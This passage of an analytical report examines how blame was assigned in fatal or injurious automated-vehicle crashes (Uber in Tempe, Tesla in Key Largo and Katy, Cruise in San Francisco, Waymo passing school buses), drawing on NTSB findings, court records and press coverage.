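| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, and her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept losing them. When a label lasted more than a moment, the software predicted that she would travel up the road, as if she were driving or cycling alongside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that.

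The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

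### The one-second delay

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, and a stop at that rate takes about 88 feet. The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

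The system never braked hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second to give itself time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, and the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. The design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown in that situation, with no hard braking to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

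The delay made the outcome worse, but the earlier errors mattered more. Herzberg was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking then at less than 0.3 g would have stopped the car in time.

The Volvo also had its own emergency brakes, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. The brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. Unlike the Tesla at Williston, Uber's car had emergency brakes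 that might have prevented the death.

### Out of the shadows

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been hard for a human or an automated driver to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. She thought Uber was probably not at fault. The police then released video from the car's dashboard camera, in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact.

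The video made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour in the following days found visibility "considerably greater" than in the recording. On 22 March a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing with a bicycle near Herzberg's path, and saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, so an ordinary driver might have noticed a person there later. But the street lights were adequate and nothing blocked the view. If investigators had accepted the chief's first impression, they would have had little reason to examine the software or the operator.

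Streetsblog USA, a news site on walking and public transport, focused on the street, pointing out that the speed limit was 45 mph and that pedestrians had crossed at that spot before. The median had a brick feature that looked like a path, although signs directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet away. Tempe later replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

When the NTSB released its evidence in November 2019, KPBS (2019) reported that the car had not recognised Herzberg "as a jaywalking pedestrian", a phrase that described a software flaw but also identified her by her offence. Reports of the Board's public meeting later that month emphasised other causes. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM described a distracted safety driver as the main cause, while the FreightWaves headline *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* focused on the company.

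### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Arizona prosecutors considered Uber and Vasquez separately. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Polk wrote, without explaining in detail, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She sent the case back for further work on what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

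In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to a television show on her own phone while checking work messages on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The criminal case thus ended with the conviction of the person in the driver's seat, as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The conviction could punish Vasquez's inattention, but it did not require anyone to change the software or supervise other operators better.

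### What the order of causes conveys

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor "the driving environment" and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It traced all three failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

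The first sentence of the Board's statement describes a driver looking at a phone. The statement does not mention the changing labels or the delayed braking, although in its detailed findings the Board criticised how Uber managed the software's limits. Design also came second in the older highway reports that Johnson and Holloway studied.

The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, placed the emphasis differently from the formal probable cause. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, Automotive Fleet reported. Both accounts can be true, but the Board's six recommendations are closer to his, since they all concern companies or governments.

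### The case for blaming the phone

Vasquez's phone use was a cause of the crash. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was within an attentive driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could have prevented the collision. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before.

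Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On her first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use while driving and could dismiss people for it. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were misled by their instruments, Vasquez needed only to watch the road.

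Uber had nevertheless made this kind of inattention more likely and harder to detect. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A colleague in the passenger seat might have noticed a 26-second lapse. The car also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, since Uber usually checked only after someone had reported a problem.

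The Board also cited research showing that people monitor a machine less carefully the more reliable it is. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which helps explain why she might have expected nothing to happen, but watching a show was still not a reasonable way to supervise a test car. Replacing her would have removed one careless operator, while live monitoring would also have addressed carelessness by other operators.

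### An unusually complete record

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used the crash to study how such failures arise. He analysed 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Sorting and comparing the details, he identified 24 patterns of risk in five groups:

- Structural patterns concern how one failure spreads to other parts of a system. At Uber, a wrong label led to a wrong path, which led to late braking.
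- Organisational patterns include gaps in expertise and supervision, such as the lack of a dedicated safety manager.
- Technological patterns include immature automation and the decision to rely on it without the Volvo's own brakes.
- Epistemic patterns concern what a company fails to find out. According to press reports, Uber took days to review some serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement.
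- Cultural patterns include commercial pressure and discouraging staff from raising concerns.

Uber told the NTSB that it restricted the brakes to avoid dangerous reactions to false alarms. Macrae cites press reports that suggest another possible motive. According to those reports, managers set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride days before the company disabled emergency braking. Both motives could be true, because sudden braking for no reason is dangerous and unpleasant. But the evidence for the second depends on journalists' sources inside a company with internal disputes.

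Macrae calls his framework provisional. It comes from one crash, and he designed his analysis to draw on existing theories of accidents, so he was likely to find patterns those theories describe. The study does not measure how much each of the 24 patterns contributed, and the crash may not have required all of them. The framework is more useful as a list of patterns to look for.

He could compile such a list because, in his judgement, the public record of this crash was uniquely extensive. A death on a public road brought in the NTSB, which has the power to investigate and routinely publishes its evidence. Uber had recorded the results its software computed at each moment, and it gave investigators a replay. By contrast, investigators could not tell from the Williston data why the Tesla had failed to detect the truck. Uber also published two reviews of its own safety practices, and employees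 talked to reporters. Many AI failures leave no wreck and fall under no agency like the NTSB, so the public depends on what the developer has recorded and is willing to release.

### What changed, and where

The knowledge needed to prevent the crash already existed. Ergonomists had studied complacency for decades, and SAE International had published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators in 2015. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and should not be called an accident. Treating it as an unprecedented first death of its kind would have been a mistake, though the particular software fault was worth recording.

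The investigation recorded and explained both the software's errors and the company's failings within 20 months. Uber, the developer, did not wait for the final report. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a limit of 25 mph, it had changed the design as well as the supervision:

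- The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to soften a collision and kept the Volvo's emergency brakes on.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber ran this test itself on a case it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Even so, the "distracted driver" label did not keep Uber from acting on the software's failure as well as the operator's.

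The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected to complete it by 2024, but by then it had sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the Board closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024.

Regulators did less. The Board asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate the reports. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter that March, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. The first point had some merit, since a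 compulsory report is of little use if nobody can judge it. But the Board had asked for a check on basic safeguards, such as monitoring operators, which does not require a general measure of how well a car drives. NHTSA's later order on crash reporting collects information only after a crash. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still describes the safety reports as voluntary and unevaluated.

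Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules for other companies. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, developers could still test there as Uber had, with a person in the car and without submitting a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application and have experts review it.

Pennsylvania, where Uber's self-driving unit was then headquartered, learned more from the crash. Officials told the NTSB that it had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. The guidance calls for developers to explain how they will deal with operator fatigue and inattention, and to use either a second operator or enhanced training above 25 mph. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there had obtained one, and all of them used two operators. Some of the industry's caution predated the crash, including Cruise's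 two-person crews, so it is hard to tell how much other developers learned from it. The public evidence is clearer on staffing than on software, because companies did not have to disclose whether their systems discarded a pedestrian's path when the pedestrian's label changed.

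## The driver pressed the accelerator: Tesla crashes in Key Largo and Katy

Tesla drivers who had switched on driver assistance pressed the accelerator in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and in Katy, Texas, in 2026. Each car then crashed and killed someone outside it. Tesla blamed the driver both times. A federal jury in Miami only partly accepted that explanation for Key Largo, while the evidence so far supports it better for Katy.

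### What McGee overrode in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 mph on roads like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) reports that he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, so Autopilot kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, and he crashed 66 seconds later.

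McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the road ended at a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. It hit the Tahoe, which struck a young couple. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

"I was looking down," McGee told the emergency operator. Distracted driving was an obvious and correct label. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds of travel at his speed, and he testified that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. An expert for the victims' side conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign.

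But Tesla had evidence that its safeguards were not working on McGee. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot when a driver is inattentive. NHTSA had credited a similar lockout when it closed its Williston inquiry. McGee often got around it by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers use Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, although its manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, thought the remedy in Tesla's later Autopilot recall would probably have suspended him that day.

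### The data Tesla could not find

Moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. It then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the snapshot remained unavailable for more than five years. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data were corrupted. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.

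In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Within minutes he found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the victims' side had spent recovering it.

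Both sides used the snapshot at trial. In a video the hacker made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed how much time an attentive driver would have had. The victims' lawyers argued that it showed a car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending. Both arguments hold. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, and even hard braking would barely have stopped it in that distance, so McGee's 11 seconds mattered far more than anything the car could have done after that detection. But a warning would still have given him a chance to brake or steer.

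In Williston, the car's data did not show why it had missed the truck. In Key Largo, the car had recorded much of what outsiders needed, but they got it only because they sued and hired a specialist. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract such data today.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in July 2025 and lasted three weeks. In August the jury took less than a day to assign 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled separately. It awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. Jurors do not publish their reasons, but the victims' side had argued that Tesla monitored drivers poorly, let them use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and failed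 to make the car warn McGee or brake. It had also emphasised Elon Musk's claims about the technology. The recovered data probably hurt Tesla too, since jurors heard how long it had taken to produce them.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash and that the evidence about the data, Musk's statements and other crashes had prejudiced the jury. She refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

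Tesla's supporters filed several briefs on 9 July. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $127 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending, objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

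The Chamber has a point, because a jury that decides one case cannot write a standard for the whole industry. But in 2017, well before this crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better.

### Full throttle in Katy

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and drove through the brick front of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food, told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had "passed out". NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, says he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also a Level 2 system, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph where the limit was 30.

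According to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the car rolled through a stop sign and failed to make a turn. Within six seconds the accelerator was all the way down, and the driver never braked. Investigators found no mechanical problem. Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. He had used the system without trouble for several deliveries that day, and his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

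Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and he has not been convicted. The evidence suggests he may have pressed the accelerator because the car was going too slowly for him, but a person who faints can also press a pedal, and normal test results afterwards do not rule out a faint. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver within a week. Their petition alleges that the system failed to detect hazards and did not properly monitor the driver, according to Covering Katy News. The fully pressed accelerator weakens the claim about hazards, though the family could still argue that the car should have cut the power. The claim about monitoring becomes much stronger if the driver fainted.

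### How the headlines changed

The press first classified Katy as an automation crash. Three days after the crash, the headline of Texas Public Radio's *Houston law firm says it plans to sue Tesla* (2026) included the phrase "a car reportedly on autopilot", which is what the driver had told the local constable's office. That same day, Tesla's head of Autopilot, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had floored the pedal. The next headlines, such as 6abc's *Tesla says driver overrode autopilot before crashing into Texas home, killing grandmother*, gave the company's version, though Tesla, like the driver, had something to lose.

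After the NTSB released its preliminary report, news coverage shifted its focus to the driver. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) described his actions without assigning a cause. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) went slightly beyond the evidence, though it hedged. A summary line in The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said that according to the NTSB "the driver, not FSD, caused" the crash, which the Board had not said. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* wrongly named the system as Autopilot. Covering Katy News, a small local outlet, was more careful than some national ones and explained that the report documented evidence and did not settle the cause.

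At Katy the car was blamed first, and better evidence moved the blame towards the driver. The reverse happened at Three Mile Island, where reporters blamed the operators first and the design came up later. Elish's moral crumple zone does not fit Katy well, because a driver who floors the accelerator has a great deal of control over the car.

### When "driver override" is a good enough answer

"Override" suggests that a person decided to take over. In Key Largo, McGee wanted to go faster, but he did not mean to take over steering or watching the road. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. After he pressed the pedal, the car still steered itself but would not use its cruise control to brake, and the only notice of this was a dashboard message. The two sides disagreed about whether the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency brakes. This is close to the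 mode confusion that aviation investigators learned to record in the 1990s, and calling it an override draws attention away from the car's design.

Full throttle is different because drivers don't floor the accelerator to get help from cruise control. A driver who does so deliberately at the end of a residential street has caused the crash in the ordinary sense. In a comment on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), Nkozi Knight argues that full accelerator input is "active human control", so the inquiry should start with the driver and treat the car's response as secondary. The post itself leaves open whether to attribute such deaths to automation or negligent driving, and notes that the Tesla in Key Largo also drove straight off the road even though it had detected where the drivable space ended.

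It is hard to think of a good reason to drive at a brick wall at 73 mph, but software that overrides the accelerator has to be right nearly every time, because a driver may need full power to get off a railway crossing or out of a truck's path. MCAS forced down the noses of two airliners, which crashed, because its designers let it override the pilots on the basis of one faulty sensor. Cutting the power once the car has left the road, which Knight raises as a possibility, would be less risky than letting software override the pedal in traffic, although it would leave less time to slow down. A car could do this whether or not its driver was using Full Self-Driving. If that is the lesson of Katy, it applies to cars in general, and classifying the crash under self-driving would send the lesson to the wrong people.

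The system's name may also be a design question. NHTSA concluded that "Autopilot" misleads drivers about what the car can do. But Cummings acknowledged in the Key Largo case that she had no empirical data showing the term confused users, and a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that only 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a larger effect in *What's in a name?* (2020), a survey of more than 2,000 American drivers. In that survey, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of four rival names. McGee's testimony fits Teoh's survey better than the German one, because he knew the car was not self-driving but still expected too much of it.

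Tesla retired the name "Autopilot" after the verdict and now adds "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". If the driver in the Katy crash really thought the system was too timid, he did not trust it too much, so neither name explains that crash well.

### How wording shifts blame

Experiments suggest that the wording of crash reports affects readers. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard and colleagues gave about 1,000 people one of three versions of a story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. One version made the pedestrian the subject of its sentences, another made the driver the subject, and the third also put the crash in the context of other crashes. People who read the driver-focused version blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less. Adding the context shifted readers' preferred remedies toward safer streets.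 The story described an ordinary crash, and the researchers measured opinions right after people read it, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it holds for automated cars.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical cases in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that standards set by juries could fail to regulate these cars properly.

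The Miami jury also assigned the human more of the blame, but it still found the car defective. Jurors had heard weeks of evidence about 23 strikeouts and missing data, while the participants had only a short description. Most people learn about a crash from something much closer to that description. If Goddard's result carries over, readers are less likely to ask about the car after seeing "Tesla driver accelerated into house" than after seeing "car reportedly on autopilot", regardless of which is more accurate.

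### NHTSA's open inquiries into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, which examines a single event, into the Katy crash. The Associated Press counted 46 such investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade. More than a dozen of those crashes killed at least one person.

In its defect inquiries, the agency instead looks for patterns. One inquiry, opened in 2024, concerns crashes in which Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, the stage that can lead to a recall. Another, opened in 2025, began with 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. They included more than a dozen crashes and fires, with nearly two dozen injuries.

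How investigators label a crash like Katy affects what these inquiries can find. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA set aside crashes in which the system was off or another vehicle was at fault, and it found a pattern in the rest. An inquiry into fog could sensibly leave out Katy, because the evening was clear and the road dry. But excluding every crash in which the driver pressed the accelerator would be a mistake, because that would also exclude Key Largo.

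## Robotaxis: Cruise's dragged pedestrian and Waymo's school buses

A robotaxi has no human driver who could press the wrong pedal or look at a phone, but police, regulators and journalists can still put its failures into familiar categories, such as another motorist's fault, a traffic violation or a software recall. All three came up after a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and after robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

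### A collision the software misplaced

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, Cruise's software used who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed to decide whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. It located the impact from where it had tracked objects just beforehand.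 It last recognised the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, and by then the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar. The software classified the collision as a side impact and had the car pull over.

The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, without waiting for anyone at Cruise to check what had happened. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because one of its wheels was spinning against the pedestrian's legs. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The error resembles absorption, since the software put an unusual collision into a common category and applied the usual response, which made her injuries worse.

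### The other driver's fault

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" and lists what the robotaxi could have done differently. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to infer one. She entered its lane again 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. It sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

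Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an event, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The Uber car in Tempe had also lost track of a pedestrian shortly before hitting her, for a different technical reason, and the NTSB had published its explanation four years before the Cruise crash. The combination of events in the Cruise crash was rare, but developers already knew that their software could lose track of a person just before a collision.

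### What Cruise left out

Cruise's first public statement described the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's hard braking, but not the dragging. Cruise also told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video Cruise played for it did not include the dragging, according to the programmer Dan Luu's outline of the Quinn Emanuel report. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this omission.

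Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while the crisis team in San Francisco realized it early the next morning. But a reconstruction by Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the contractors saw.

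Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. By then, its earlier reports had misled the agency. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. Two months later, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. E&E News wrote in *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* that the robotaxi "didn't cause the accident". General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

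These penalties were for concealment. The recall, which covered 950 copies of the driving software, addressed the design. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the misjudged side impact clearly enough for a rival to check its own cars for the same weakness. It also calls the crash a "singular incident" and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover those distances in five to fifty weeks.

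The remedy made the car stay still after such a collision, but it did not address the acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk or the late braking. The two commissioned reports made no recommendations about safety engineering, which was outside their stated scope. Exponent found that no hardware or software had failed, which Koopman takes as evidence of "functional insufficiencies", the engineering term for cases where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

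### Nineteen school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta was filmed stopping for such a bus, then driving around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, which the agency knew about from a media report, but the agency reasoned that a system driving two million miles a week had very probably done this before.

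The agency was right. The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to check its bus camera footage. Its drivers had reported no problems with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

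Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the behaviour. Waymo had designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo's engineers traced the problem in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

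On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo that five violations had occurred after a 5 November letter had assured the district that the updates were in place. The violations happened while the updates were still being rolled out, so they do not show that the correction failed, but the district had reason to feel misled. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), a 24 November email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall.

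Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already updated their software, so nobody had to bring in a car and the filing changed nothing on the road. The filing was useful for its public explanation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

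Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations, and on 23 January the NTSB opened its own investigation.

### The assistant who answered "No"

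The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

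The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. The agent did make a mistake, and without it the car might have stayed put. Calling the cause "human error" suggests retraining one worker, but it doesn't explain what the agent could see on the screen or why a single answer was enough to send the car past a bus. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" usually describes someone at the controls, whereas this agent was in another state and had answered one question.

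Crash reports that list a remote operator as the driver may soon be common. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla filed one for the first time in 2026, after a car hit a tree stump at 2 mph. The Senate has also investigated how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

### An inquiry into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

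The update may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. Austin's numbers suggest a decline, from 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks to five in the next nine, although those nine weeks included school holidays.

Outsiders cannot check the agency's comparison because NHTSA marked both the total and the number reported by Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), which describes the filing. Of the 24 cases Austin had published by mid-January, 19 predated the end of the rollout, whereas most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. NHTSA presumably included later incidents, or ones that only Waymo had reported. Waymo says it has received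 no citations since March, but the NTSB added a violation on 25 March to its investigation. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and follows up, and schools were closed for the summer for part of the time since March.

### What a violation count leaves out

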